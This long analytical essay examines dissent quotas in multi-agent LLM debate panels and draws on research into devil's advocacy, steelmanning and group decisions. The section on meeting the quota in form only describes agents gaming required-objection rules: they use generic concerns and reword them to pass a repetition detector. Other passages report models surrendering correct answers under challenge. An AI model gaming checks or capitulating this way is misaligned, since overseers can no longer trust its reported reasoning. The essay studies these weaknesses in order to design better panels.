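A better-founded threshold would come from past discussions where the right answer is known. In *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Morandi (2026) has a separate model score the panel's agreement from 0 to 1 after each round. His software compares how likely that score would be if the discussion had usefully converged with how likely it would be if it hadn't. It adds up this evidence across rounds and stops the discussion when the evidence is strong enough. Morandi estimated the two likelihoods from 40 questions for each test,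 none of which he used for evaluation.

The panel combined models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On school mathematics, discussions stopped after 1.01 rounds on average and the answers were 97% accurate, compared with 99% after a fixed five rounds. The shorter procedure needed about four model calls instead of 15. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the agreement scores were similar whether the panel had agreed on a right or a wrong answer. The software therefore ran to its limit of eight rounds on 99.5% of the questions.

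Morandi uses agreement to end a discussion, while a dissent quota uses it to prolong one. Both depend on the agreement score being a guide to whether the answer is right. If right and wrong agreements produce the same scores, moving the threshold from 70% to 80% or 90% only changes how often the panel orders dissent. A threshold that is useful for arithmetic may be useless for general knowledge. It is harder to find out whether a useful threshold exists for decisions about software strategy, since nobody has an answer key.

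In *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, Wang, Xie and colleagues replace the agreement threshold with an estimate of correctness. After each round, their system finds the most similar discussions in a set with known answers and calculates a cautiously low estimate of how often the panel's answer was right in them. It acts on the current answer only if that estimate exceeds a level the user sets, and it can pass doubtful questions to a person. This requires similar questions with known answers, which someone choosing between one repository and several is unlikely to have.

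### Choosing the dissenters and instructing them

The Council's agreement check sends its prompt to the two "most likely dissenters", but these are often the members already dissenting. If a panel of five splits four to one, the lone dissenter is the obvious choice for one prompt. If a panel of 18 splits 13 to 5, both prompts could go to members of the minority. That would give them another chance to develop their case, which may be useful, but nobody in the majority would have to question the consensus.

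When a panel is unanimous, the coordinator has to guess which members to ask for dissent. It may well choose a persona such as Socrates, whose job in the Council is to question everything, and get objections that reflect the persona more than any weakness in the plan. The first-round analyses are a better guide, because the members wrote them before seeing one another's. An agent that started with a different answer and gave it up has at least one argument that the panel may have dropped. The instructions don't tell the coordinator to look for such agents, though it could.

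The request for an objection also assumes that the majority has made a mistake, because it ends by asking what the majority is "getting wrong". An agent that can't find a mistake may exaggerate a small problem. The counterfactual prompt presents the error as only a supposition and asks what evidence would change the decision, so the answer can be useful even if the majority is right. For example, an agent might say that the company should split its repository if a routine test of the code starts taking more than 20 minutes.

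An agent may get conflicting instructions during a single discussion. Under the June 2026 copy, members in the second round must defend their first position if it was correct, though they can't be sure it was, and must not change it merely because others disagree. An agent that defends its position by repeating its original argument can then fail another check, the novelty gate. The coordinator then tells it to respond to a colleague's challenge and asks, "What changes?" An agent that has agreed with the majority may instead be told to argue against it. Each instruction makes sense alone, but together they make it hard to know why an agent's position changed.

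### Whether anyone answers the objections

After the enforcement checks, the Council holds its final round, which keeps the ban on new arguments from nyk_builderz's original post. The final prompt doesn't include the objections the coordinator has just ordered, and no step requires another member to reply to them. A coordinator could pass them on without being told to, but a member who thought of a good reply couldn't give it without breaking the ban.

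In the June 2026 copy, a separate model called the Chairman writes the verdict. It takes no part in the discussion but receives the first-round analyses, second-round replies and final statements. It is unclear from the instructions whether the second-round replies include the ordered objections. Under the same instructions, the Chairman must also not invent positions that no member held. An agent told by the coordinator to assume the consensus is wrong doesn't necessarily hold the alternative it describes, so the Chairman could leave that alternative out and still follow its instructions.

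So the required objections may never reach the rest of the panel or the reader. They could still affect the agents that write them, because having to describe the best alternative might change an agent's own final position. But this is a much smaller role than the one implied by the README, which describes members as forced to challenge one another's claims.

Tessl's automated review of the first version recommended checking, before the verdict, that the panel had met the quota and completed the counterfactual step. That check would confirm that the objections exist. The panel could also add a short round in which each member of the majority names the strongest objection, answers it, and says whether they still support the plan. This would record which objections had changed a vote and which had gone unanswered.

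nyk's software doesn't keep that record at present. Each verdict ends with a block of data about the session, including the size of the panel, the number of rounds and any failed connections to a model provider. There is no entry for whether the agreement check fired, who received the prompts or whether anyone changed position afterwards. The instructions mention plans for benchmarking once users have collected five to ten real sessions, but someone would have to read the full transcripts to learn anything about the quota.

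### Meeting the quota in form only

An agent that must object can always raise concerns that apply to almost any plan, such as the need for more testing, the risk of rising costs or the chance that requirements could change. The Council's rule that two objections must not overlap prevents straightforward copying, but it still allows generic pairs such as "this may cost too much" and "this may take too long". Crosley's detector looks for concerns that repeat the same language, so an agent can get past it by choosing different words.

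To prevent empty replies, the Council's novelty gate requires every second-round reply to contain a claim, test, risk or framing of the problem that was absent from the same member's first analysis. This would catch the kind of repetition Crosley describes in an early version of his system, where agents argued about database indexes for three rounds. They disagreed in the first round, mostly restated themselves in the second, and by the third were making nearly identical arguments in different words.

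But the gate compares each reply only with that member's own earlier text. Suppose one of five agents notices in the first round that a plan has no way to recover lost data, and the other four repeat the point in the second round. All four replies pass because the point is new to each of those agents, although the panel has learned nothing. The gate can therefore reward agents for copying one another. Comparing each reply with everything the panel had already written would fix this, though irrelevant new points would still pass.

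A minority report helps differently, by preserving an objection for the reader even if the panel rejects it. The Council's verdict has a section for dissenting positions and their strongest arguments, and deliberate is meant to keep such positions in full. Crosley's software blocks a decision if an agent dissented and nobody recorded its concerns. These measures work even if the other agents respond poorly to dissent, because a person can read the objection and judge it.

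The panel's report should identify which objections the coordinator ordered. Suppose five agents all support a release and two of them then write objections on request. If the report calls these "dissenting positions", the reader may think the panel split three to two. Conversely, if two agents really do oppose the release, the reader may mistake their objections for a formality. Stating beside each objection how the agent voted and whether it was told to object would prevent both mistakes.

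The June 2026 verdict also has a section called "Kill Criteria", for measurable events that would show the decision to be wrong within a stated time. Filling in this section may be the best use for the counterfactual prompt, half of which asks what evidence would reverse the decision, but the instructions don't connect the two. If they did, the required dissent would give the user something to check after the discussion, even if every agent still supported the plan.

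### Turning disagreement down, or spending effort on it

A quota adds dissent when agents agree, whereas MACI adjusts the level of dissent throughout the discussion. It does this with a "contentiousness" number in the agents' instructions. At 0.9 they challenge each other aggressively, and at 0.5 they build on points of agreement. The number starts at 0.9 when the evidence is weak and the agents disagree strongly, and at 0.7 when the evidence is good and they mostly agree. It then falls when further discussion stops reducing the disagreement or the uncertainty about the answer.

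This is close to the opposite of a dissent quota, because early agreement backed by good evidence leads to a gentler discussion. In one of Chang and Chang's examples, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus diagnosed a patient with jaundice. At first, GPT-4o favoured hepatitis C and Claude favoured hepatitis B. Over four rounds, the setting fell from 0.9 to 0.3 and the disagreement between their probabilities from 0.22 to 0.03. They settled on hepatitis C, which was correct.

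Across 1,500 cases, the full system, which began with argument and moved towards cooperation, got the diagnosis right 77.8% of the time. Accuracy was 73.9% when Chang and Chang kept contentiousness high throughout and 71.8% when they kept it low. However, the experiment used pairs of models that are now old, and Chang and Chang tuned the system with the changing setting in place. They also didn't test bringing argument back after the agents have settled, which is what a quota does.

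Chang and Chang also report a benefit in rating the political slant of 619 news articles, but their measure is less convincing because it counts a rating as better if it is closer to neutral. Some articles are slanted, and if two agents compromise on a neutral rating for a slanted article, they have agreed on a wrong answer.

*Graduated Dissent* (2026) proposes using extra computation where models disagree. Two models answer separately, and a third program, the comparator, rates how serious any difference is. If the two answers have the same conclusion, main steps and assumptions, the system accepts the answer. If the difference is minor, it accepts the answer with a note about uncertainty. It runs the computation-heavy part of the procedure only if the difference is serious.

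Whether a difference between two answers is serious depends on the kind of task, so the comparator divides it by the difference normally expected for that task. If correct proofs usually differ by 0.1 on some scale and correct essays by 0.5, a difference of 0.4 could be alarming for proofs, where the ratio is 4, but unremarkable for essays, where it is 0.8.

When the ratio is high, each model writes the strongest case for the other's answer and then criticises that case. The comparator checks whether the models still disagree. If they do, the system uses an outside check, such as a proof checker or a test that runs the code. If no outside check is suitable, it passes the disagreement to a person. Objections in this system therefore lead to a definite next step, unlike those in the Council.

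When two models give incompatible answers, at least one must be wrong, so checking them is likely to be worthwhile. If models with different weaknesses agree, their answer is more likely to be right than either model's answer alone. But when both models make the same error, the comparator finds no difference and the system accepts the answer. A dissent quota is meant to catch these shared errors.

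*Graduated Dissent* tries to account for shared errors when it sets the threshold. It recommends collecting test cases in which both models made the same mistake, then lowering the threshold until, for example, 90% of those cases would get the more intensive treatment. This is unlikely to work well, because two models that make the same mistake can produce answers as similar as two models that are both right. A threshold low enough to catch most shared errors would therefore also catch most correct agreements. The system would end up checking nearly everything and lose the savings that were the reason for grading disagreement.

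The proposal has no experimental results yet. Its planned test would use 1,000 mathematical and scientific derivations, 800 of them with a single deliberate error, and compare the full procedure with simpler forms of checking. None of the four planned conditions requires models to dissent when they agree, so even a successful test wouldn't show whether effort is better spent on cases where models agree or on cases where they disagree.

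## A steelman compared with an objection

The README of the Council of High Intelligence calls for a steelman, but the program's prompts require less. An agent required to dissent can respond in four ways, each more demanding than the last: deny the panel's conclusion, name a flaw in it, propose an alternative, or make the strongest case for the alternative and say what evidence would decide between it and the panel's conclusion.

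### Four ways to disagree

One sample question in the Council's instructions, as Open Skill Index reproduces them, is whether to use microservices (many small programs) or a monolith (one big one). Suppose five agents consider this for an online shop that runs on one big program. They agree to split the program into separate services for the catalogue, payments and deliveries, mainly because none of the shop's teams can release a change until every team's changes are ready.

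An agent can deny the conclusion by writing that the shop shouldn't split its program, but it could object to any plan this way without reading it. *RedDebate* (2025) describes a system in which models argue with one another to make their answers safer. Its "devil" agent is told to disagree with its targets whether or not they are correct, and to keep disagreeing even if their answers improve. It must also give counterarguments. But because it would disagree either way, the other agents can't treat its disagreement as evidence that an answer is wrong.

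An agent has to look at the plan to name a flaw in it. It might point out that a purchase now happens inside one program, but after the split would depend on messages between three services, any of which could fail halfway. This is useful to know, and the five agents can accept it, add a line about handling failed messages and carry on with the split.

An alternative gives them something to compare the plan with. For instance, the shop could keep one program but divide it into modules with strict boundaries, so that the payments team can't change the catalogue's code. The agent hasn't yet given anyone a reason to prefer this option.

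A steelman gives the reason. The agent might argue that the teams delay one another because their code is tangled, and that splitting it into services would leave it just as tangled, with a network between the parts. Strict modules would force the teams to untangle it. A purchase would still happen inside one program, so the shop would be less likely to take a customer's money and lose the order. The shop's twelve engineers wouldn't have to learn to run several services at once, and if a module later needed to become a service, its boundaries would already exist.

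The agent would then suggest that the shop review its last 50 late releases, which could settle the matter. If most were late because two teams had changed the same code, modules should be enough. If most were late because finished changes had to wait for another team's unrelated work, separate services would help more.

A complete steelman must contain more than an objection, but a short objection can be more useful to the panel. Crosley's penetration tester only named a flaw, but the flaw was serious. A panel doesn't need an alternative before rejecting a plan that breaks the law.

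### Why a steelman is harder

Allen claims that a forced steelman is harder than mere disagreement, and the example supports him. Objections don't have to be consistent with each other. If one agent says the split will take too long and another says the team will rush it, both count towards the Council's quota. But a single case for keeping one program can't assume both that the team is small and that it has people to spare.

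The case also has to answer the majority's best reason for the split, which is to fix the late releases. The objection about failed messages doesn't address them, and an agent that defended modules without mentioning late releases would be ignoring the problem the shop wanted to solve.

Someone who favours a single program must also be able to accept the case as their own. Many arguments for a view fail this test. For example, an opponent might write that the shop should keep its program because the staff are used to it, choosing that argument because it is easy to refute.

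All this makes a steelman hard for a person. A language model can write a coherent, courteous page in a few seconds, and the hard part for a model is finding out whether the arguments are true of this particular shop. An agent that has never seen the release records can only guess that tangled code is the problem. Being hard to write doesn't make a steelman more useful to the panel, so what matters for a quota is Allen's other claim, that a steelman produces output of a different quality.

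### Tests of a good steelman

The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the ideological Turing test in a post on Econlib (2011). You pass if you can state an opposing view as clearly and persuasively as the people who hold it. Caplan was responding to another economist, Paul Krugman, who had said that liberals can explain what conservatives think but conservatives can't do the reverse. Caplan, a libertarian, suggested that he join five liberals with doctorates in social science in a chat room. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and vote on who was the impostor. Krugman would then do the same among libertarians. If readers could only guess, about one vote in six would go to the impostor.

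In *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2011), a libertarian who tried to argue like a liberal reports that more readers thought he had failed than succeeded. He thinks this was partly because they knew his real views, and partly because he used too little aggressive rhetoric. The second reason points to a weakness in the test, since someone can understand a view well and still get the tone wrong.

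*On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche* explains the reasoning behind the test, which is that an opponent who can pass as an advocate presumably has an advocate's understanding. That inference is less safe with language models, because they have learned from a great deal of advocates' writing and can reproduce its tone and usual arguments without working out whether those arguments apply.

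The philosopher Daniel Dennett's rules for criticism, which he named after the game theorist Anatol Rapoport, say that a critic should first restate the target's position so clearly and fairly that the target says, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way." The critic should then list points of agreement, especially unusual ones, and mention anything learned from the target before criticising. The Council has a two-member mode that follows some of this advice in a different order. According to Open Skill Index, each member says where its opponent is wrong before saying where the opponent is right.

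In *Rapoport's First Rule and Efficient Reading*, Muehlhauser (2016) observes that almost nobody in scientific and philosophical debates follows the rule about restating a position, and that doing so may often not be worth the effort. Still, as a reader who wants a quick impression of a debate, he finds it very valuable when people follow the rule. Someone who reads a panel's verdict without the transcript is in much the same situation.

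Both tests need someone who holds the view, and a unanimous panel has no such member. A designer could look for supporters outside the panel, such as engineers who have published arguments for single programs. The coordinator could then mix the steelman written to order with five cases by real supporters and see whether a judge picks it out more often than the one time in six expected by chance.

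### What people gain from considering the opposite

Psychologists have tested related instructions on people, although mostly on people working alone. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) tested ways to correct the habit of judging new information by what one already believes. It reported two experiments with 150 participants, one on new evidence about social issues and the other on how people check their impressions of someone's personality. Some participants were told to consider the opposite, or read material that made the opposite possibility more obvious. Others were told to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Considering the opposite reduced bias more than trying to be fair did.

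That is mildly encouraging for people who write prompts, because it suggests that a specific task works better than an appeal to be open-minded. But the participants only had to consider the opposite, not build the best case for it, and the outcome measured was bias rather than accuracy.

Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, measured accuracy by asking 101 students in Basel to date 40 historical events, such as the discovery of electricity, and then to date them again. About half the students simply gave a second estimate. The others used a method that Herzog and Hertwig call dialectical bootstrapping. They saw their first estimate, assumed it was wrong, thought of reasons why, decided whether those reasons made it too high or too low, and gave a new estimate.

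They then averaged each student's two estimates. The average had 4.1% less error than the first estimate alone when students used the four steps to make the second, and 0.3% less when they simply tried again. Averaging a student's first estimate with another student's reduced error more, by 7.1%.

Averaging matters because a second estimate can help even when it is worse than the first. Suppose the first is too high by e years and the second is off by s years, where s is negative if the estimate is too low. The average is off by (e + s)/2, which is a smaller error than e when s is between −3e and e. If an event happened in 1800 and the first estimate is 1810, any second estimate between 1770 and 1810 improves the average. An opposing view can therefore be quite poor and still useful if it errs in the other direction.

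The shop can't average one program and three services. When a panel has to choose between options, an opposing case improves the answer only if it leads to a better choice. The students in Herzog and Hertwig's study didn't reliably get closer to the truth by reconsidering. Their second dates, taken alone, were about four years more accurate than their first, a difference small enough to be chance. The result applies more naturally to panels that estimate a cost or a completion date, which can be averaged.

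Even the advantage over a second try is in doubt. White and Antonakis, in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*, reanalysed the data and found that students who simply tried again repeated their first date 20% of the time, compared with less than 1% for those who followed the four steps. Herzog and Hertwig had used each student's median change across the 40 events. If averaging improves 17 of a student's dates, worsens 15 and leaves 8 unchanged because the student repeated them, the median change is zero, however large the improvements are.

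White and Antonakis instead compared each student's median error before and after averaging. By that measure, both groups improved by 5.1 years, as did another control group that Herzog and Hertwig had added to rule out an effect of the prizes.

Herzog and Hertwig (2013), in *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, conceded that the advantage depends on the measure. They defended their choice of measure by arguing that people hesitate to change their answers, so a method that overcomes this hesitation should get credit for doing so. That argument is reasonable if changing an answer usually helps.

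Gomilsek, Hoffrage and Marewski (2024), in *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, give reason to doubt that it does. They had 285 people estimate facts about animals, such as the brain weight of an Asian elephant. With everyone included, the four steps reduced error about as much as trying again. The steps did better only when the researchers left out the fifth of each group that gained most and the fifth that gained least.

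Averaging typically made answers better for 44% of the people who followed the four steps and worse for 34%, compared with 15% and 4% of those who simply tried again. So the instruction made people change their answers much more, for better and for worse. Gomilsek and colleagues point out that if a first estimate was right, any reasons a person finds against it are likely to be misleading. The Council's counterfactual prompt carries the same risk, because it starts with an instruction to assume that the consensus is wrong.

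### How well models argue against their own view

No published experiment appears to have compared a forced steelman with a plain objection in a panel of models. Such a test would keep the panel, the trigger and the word limit the same and change only what the dissenters have to write. The nearest evidence is about how well models argue for positions that differ from their own, and how they respond to a strong case against their own answer.

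Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, collected 300 questions with no agreed answer, most of them moral dilemmas. They asked o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each question five times, and again in different words, and kept the 145 on which every model's view was stable. The models then debated one another, sometimes arguing for their own view and sometimes against it, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the winner.

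All four models won more often when they argued for their own view. This could mean that an agent told to steelman a view makes a weaker case for it than an agent that holds it, but the judge's own views could also explain the result. In repeated debates on the same question, with both sides arguing at the same time, the judge, Haiku, picked the same side about 85% of the time. If Haiku shared the debaters' views, as models with similar training often might, they would have won more often on their own side even with equally good arguments.

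In a separate comparison with the opposite result, GPT-5 read pairs of arguments that a model had written for and against its own view on the same question. GPT-5 rated the arguments against the model's own view as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also contained more evidence and examples, and attacked the opposing side more. No human judges took part, and nobody checked whether the evidence was sound. Still, a designer can probably expect a steelman that these models, or their stronger successors, write on instruction to read well.

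A well-written steelman is a problem if the agents reading it can't tell a good case from a bad one. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) put 327 questions to two small models and challenged their answers with 17 opponents. When the model was right and its opponent wrong, Qwen3-8B finished with the right answer 53% of the time and Gemma-2 9B only 25%. When the model was wrong and its opponent right, Qwen finished with the right answer 84% of the time and Gemma 93%. Abbasloo and Cheng describe this as close to unconditional surrender.

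Caplan suggested that if people can explain a view correctly and still disagree with it, the view is less likely to be right. By that reasoning, an agent that writes a good steelman and keeps its vote strengthens the majority's case. But this holds only if the agent would have changed its vote for a sound argument and not for an unsound one, and these two models were swayed by both.

Training can improve this. Abbasloo and Cheng had each model answer a question, write the strongest case against its own answer in a separate context, and rule on that case before answering again. They rewarded correct rulings as well as correct answers. Against a set of leading models, the rate of giving up right answers was 25 percentage points lower for Qwen, and 36 points lower for Gemma, than with conventional training.

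When Abbasloo and Cheng removed the content of the opposing case, along with the part of the reward that depended on it, between half and two thirds of the gain disappeared. So the model seems to learn more from a real argument than from empty opposition, though the experiment can't separate the effect of the argument from that of the reward. The result is also little evidence on whether a panel of already trained models needs a full steelman or could manage with a well-chosen objection, because the experiment was about training a single model and the opposing case was always meant to be the strongest one.

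### Criticism of steelmanning

The strongest case an agent can build for a view may differ from the one its supporters make. Rob Bensinger, in *ITT-passing and civility are good; "charity" is bad; steelmanning is niche*, regards steelmanning as useful in a few situations but a bad habit in most arguments. He argues that replacing someone's argument with a better one makes it harder to learn what they believe and to notice where they went wrong. He would rather people tried to pass Caplan's test. He quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who wrote in 2017 that steelmanned versions of his arguments rarely resemble his actual views.

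Bensinger uses "steelman" to mean any improved version of an argument, including one its supporters never made. Requiring supporters to accept the steelman helps, but it can still leave out their actual reasons. The shop's engineers might want to keep their program because the last big rebuild ended badly. They would happily accept the argument about tangled code, and the panel would never hear about the rebuild.

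In the comments on *ITT-passing and civility are good*, one reader argues that steelmanning is for working out what is true, not for understanding another person. If Alice rejects Bob's plan to spend the family holiday at an amusement park, she should check whether some version of the plan would work, even if it isn't the one Bob had in mind. A panel choosing software is mostly in Alice's position. But when an agent or a person has actually disagreed, the coordinator should pass on what they wrote instead of asking for a stronger version.

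A fluent model can also make a false view persuasive. In *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026), agents running Llama 3 could accept or challenge solutions that another model had made wrong on purpose, and they challenged them only about 60% of the time. The writer of a steelman may be misled as well. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) describes how models build on an assumption in the question. If a user asks whether science has proved that small doses of the flavouring MSG are harmful, a model may amplify the suggestion of harm and neglect the competing evidence. An order to assume that the consensus is wrong pushes a model towards one view much more strongly than such a question does.

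The best protection is to require the evidence that would settle the question. An agent's skill at writing doesn't change what is in the shop's release records. Designers can also make the other agents judge the steelman before they give their final answers. Abbasloo and Cheng found that skipping this step did not improve the results of models without the special training, and that one of them, Qwen, did worse. Neither measure helps much with long-term strategy questions, where the deciding evidence may take years to arrive.

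Shared blind spots are harder to deal with. Suppose the shop's releases are late because one overworked manager has to approve each of them. All five agents have treated the delay as a problem of software structure, and the agent defending modules does too. The panel ends up with a well-argued choice between two plans that won't help. A dissenter can argue vigorously and still keep the premise that misled everyone. A plain objection that nobody had checked why releases were late would be more useful here than the steelman.

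One reply is to get the opposing case from a different source. In Herzog and Hertwig's experiment, another student's estimate helped more than a student's own second thoughts. Gomilsek and colleagues found that people gained more often from someone else's first estimate than from their own second one. A panel could use a different company's model or, better, someone who works at the shop. Gathering the evidence the steelman calls for might also expose the mistake by accident. Anyone who went through 50 late releases to count code conflicts would probably notice that most of them had been waiting for the same signature.

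## Dissent that is assigned and dissent that is held

A quota can add only assigned dissent to a panel, because a coordinator can order an agent to write an objection but can't order it to reach a different answer. Suppose the online shop's panel adds a sixth agent. If that agent, working alone, recommends keeping one program, its objection to the split is held dissent, because it reflects the answer the agent gives when nobody has told it to object. If the agent recommended the split and then argued for one program at the coordinator's request, its objection is assigned dissent.

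Whether an objection is assigned or held doesn't affect the soundness of its argument. But a held objection is also evidence about the plan, because an agent looked at the same facts and reached a different conclusion. An assigned objection shows only that the coordinator prompted an agent to object, so its value depends entirely on its content. People also respond differently to an objection when they know that somebody asked for it.

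### Devil's advocates compared with no dissent

Management researchers tested assigned dissent on people decades before anyone built a panel of language models. They concentrated on devil's advocacy, in which someone attacks the proposed plan, and dialectical inquiry, in which the critic also proposes a counter-plan. The counter-plan brings dialectical inquiry closer to a steelman.

Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry both have a good record. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, reviews 52 studies and counts a 1986 comparison by Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan among those showing that the two methods can improve decisions. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, found that groups using either method produced better recommendations than their members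 did on average when working alone, so the methods seem to work by helping groups use the abilities they already have. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that groups with a devil's advocate considered more alternatives and chose a better recommendation.

It is less clear whether the critic needs a counter-plan. According to Fjermestad, the experiments favour devil's advocacy, in which the critic only objects, while case and field studies support dialectical inquiry, in which the critic also proposes an alternative. The experiments therefore do not support the idea that a counter-plan works better than a plain objection. But most of them used students, who may have little to build a counter-plan from when working on a written case. Most of the field studies used practising managers, whose leaders took part in the process.

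These researchers usually compared assigned dissent with a group seeking consensus or with advice from an expert, so their results don't show how it compares with real disagreement. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) accept that devil's advocacy raises the quality of decisions, citing a 1990 meta-analysis by Charles Schwenk. But they point out that the benefit might come from the structure the method gives a discussion rather than from the dissent.

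### When people know that the dissenter is playing a part

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth compared assigned dissent with dissent that appeared sincere. She describes two experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, four people sat at a table divided by partitions and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to agree on compensation, choosing from eight bands ranging from under $75,000 to over $525,000. Nemeth knew from earlier tests that everyone would pick a low figure.

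Each participant saw scripted messages that appeared to come from the other three. Two of the three agreed with the participant. The third either agreed as well, argued sincerely for high compensation, or argued for it because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate made identical arguments.

Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting their own position, as if they had been persuading themselves that they were right.

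The second experiment in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested whether a better devil's advocate would close the gap. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and an accomplice typed the dissenter's comments from a script. In one version, nobody knew what the devil's advocate thought. In another, everyone knew that she disagreed with the case she was making, and in a third, everyone knew that she agreed with it. In the fourth, the same comments came from someone who had spoken up without being assigned to. Afterwards, participants suggested as many solutions as they could.

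The three devil's advocates did equally badly. Only the dissenter who had spoken up unprompted led people to produce more solutions and more creative ones. Most surprisingly, even the devil's advocate who believed her case didn't have this effect. She held the same view and gave the same arguments as the unprompted dissenter, and everyone knew she believed it, but the experimenter's request was enough to remove the benefit. Nemeth's explanation, which she also gives to Schlitz in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that you can't argue with someone who is pretending, because there is no point in trying to change her mind.

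However, an accomplice or a computer also supplied the supposedly sincere dissenter's words in both experiments, so the experiments varied what participants believed about why she objected. If agents on a panel respond to that information as people do, which these experiments can't show, a coordinator might get more from ordered dissent by not revealing that it was ordered. Labelling an objection as ordered in the panel's report may also lead the reader to take it less seriously, though the label is still worth including.

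Nemeth allows that one form of assigned dissent comes close to dissent that is sincerely held. At the investment firm Finchwood Capital, staff who have decided to buy a stock spend several days writing a case against the purchase and then answer questions about it. This is much nearer to a steelman than to the 150-word objection that the Council of High Intelligence requires. But she offers it as an example and doesn't report a test of it.

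### Groups that disagree before they talk

*Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) compared real disagreement with the use of a devil's advocate among 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups, all three members already preferred the same option, and in others one member preferred a different one. Half of the conditions added a devil's advocate. The researchers measured how strongly each group tended to look for information that supported its preferred option, a bias that makes a bad choice hard to discover. Real differences of preference reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did, partly because they made the groups less confident.

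Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001) report that ordered dissent from a devil's advocate also reduces the bias, but by less than sincere dissent does. This helps to reconcile Nemeth's results with the management studies, because ordered dissent can be better than none and worse than sincere dissent, and the management studies usually left sincere dissent out. The management researchers also rated decisions, while Nemeth counted thoughts and solutions from people who had faced a dissenter on a screen. She found that a devil's advocate makes people more defensive than sincere dissent does, which doesn't show that a group would be better off with no objection at all.

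The two kinds of dissent may also work together. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009), groups of three divided money between two alternatives over a series of decisions. People often put more into a failing choice because they have already put so much into it. Groups did this less when their members had disagreed from the start and they also used a devil's advocate.

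None of this shows that sincere dissent leads to right answers. In 2006, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tested whether it does, using a hidden-profile task like those Mansuri and colleagues later gave to agents. Each group of three students chose a pilot for an airline from four candidates. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and six bad. But each student saw only part of this information, which showed three good points and three bad for the best candidate, and four good and two bad for each of the others.

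The students chose a pilot individually, and the experimenters then formed groups according to those choices. The table shows how many of the 135 groups chose the best pilot.

| Members' choices before the discussion | Groups | Chose the best pilot |
|---|---|---|
| All the same, and wrong | 28 | 7% |
| Different, and all wrong | 46 | 26% |
| Different, with one member right | 42 | 62% |
| Members had all the information | 19 | 100% |

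In the groups in the second row, nobody began with the right answer. Disagreement still helped, since members who disagreed had to talk about the evidence. Groups whose members' choices differed talked for about 26 minutes and mentioned 71% of the available information, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for groups whose choices matched. In one group that agreed from the start, the members named their favourite and finished without mentioning any of the information.

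The gap between 7% and 26% is only just statistically significant, and an earlier test found no benefit from disagreement. In their original 1985 study, Stasser and Titus gave members of some groups information meant to divide them. Of those groups, 12% found the right answer, compared with 24% of groups meant to agree. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues suggest that the information often failed to divide people. They avoided this problem by forming groups from the students' actual choices, but this meant they couldn't assign students entirely at random.

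There are two reasons to be cautious about applying the result to panels. First, in this task a group whose members all agree on the usual favourites is always wrong, so the result can't show how much dissent harms a group whose members are all right. Second, the students could talk for as long as they liked. Agents with a fixed number of rounds and a word limit can't respond to disagreement by talking longer, so they may benefit less from it.

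### The Church's devil's advocate

The Catholic Church relied on a devil's advocate for about four centuries, which suggests that ordered dissent can work. Nemeth recounts that in 1587 the Church began to search systematically for everything negative about a proposed saint. An official called the promoter of the faith looked for flaws in the candidate's character and natural explanations for supposed miracles, while another advocate argued the candidate's side. An encyclopedia entry, *Devil's Advocate*, calls the nickname misleading because the promoter was acting for the Church, which wanted a strict investigation.

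Pope John Paul II reduced the devil's advocate's adversarial role in 1983. The office survives, although Nemeth writes that the Church eliminated the traditional position. CNA (2024) interviewed the officeholder, Monsignor Alberto Royo Mejía, and described his function as the one the devil's advocate used to perform.

The philosopher Agnes Callard defends the office of devil's advocate in The Point. She argues that groups tend to be biased in predictable ways. People looking for saints want someone to venerate, just as people investigating a crime want someone to blame. An official who doesn't have to believe the opposing case can restrain that enthusiasm, as a defence lawyer does at a trial. As evidence, Callard cites the Church under John Paul II, which canonized more people than it had in the previous four hundred years. She concludes that the process became less rigorous once the devil's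 advocate had a smaller role.

This is weak evidence for assigned dissent because the 1983 reform also cut the waiting period after a candidate's death from 50 years to five and halved the number of miracles required, according to doc.surf's *Dicastery for the Causes of Saints*. Either change would produce more saints. A larger number of saints also doesn't show that the Church made more mistakes, since there is no independent way to check.

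The office also had advantages that a dissent quota lacks. A case could take decades, the promoter could examine the evidence, and an opposing advocate answered the objections. An agent on the Council writes a short reply that nobody has to answer. If the Church's system did work, the time, the evidence and the opposing advocate may have mattered more than the order to object.

Callard's essay illustrates Nemeth's findings better than the history of the Church does. At college in 1993, she told her class that devil's advocacy destroys the trust that conversation depends on, and she persuaded them to ban it for the year. She believed none of this, but her classmates didn't know she was playing devil's advocate, and her speech worked on them as sincere dissent would have. Callard now regards this as an abuse of the role, because she took over the discussion when she should have raised some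 concerns. A coordinator that hides its orders to dissent from the other agents risks letting the assigned dissenter take over in the same way.

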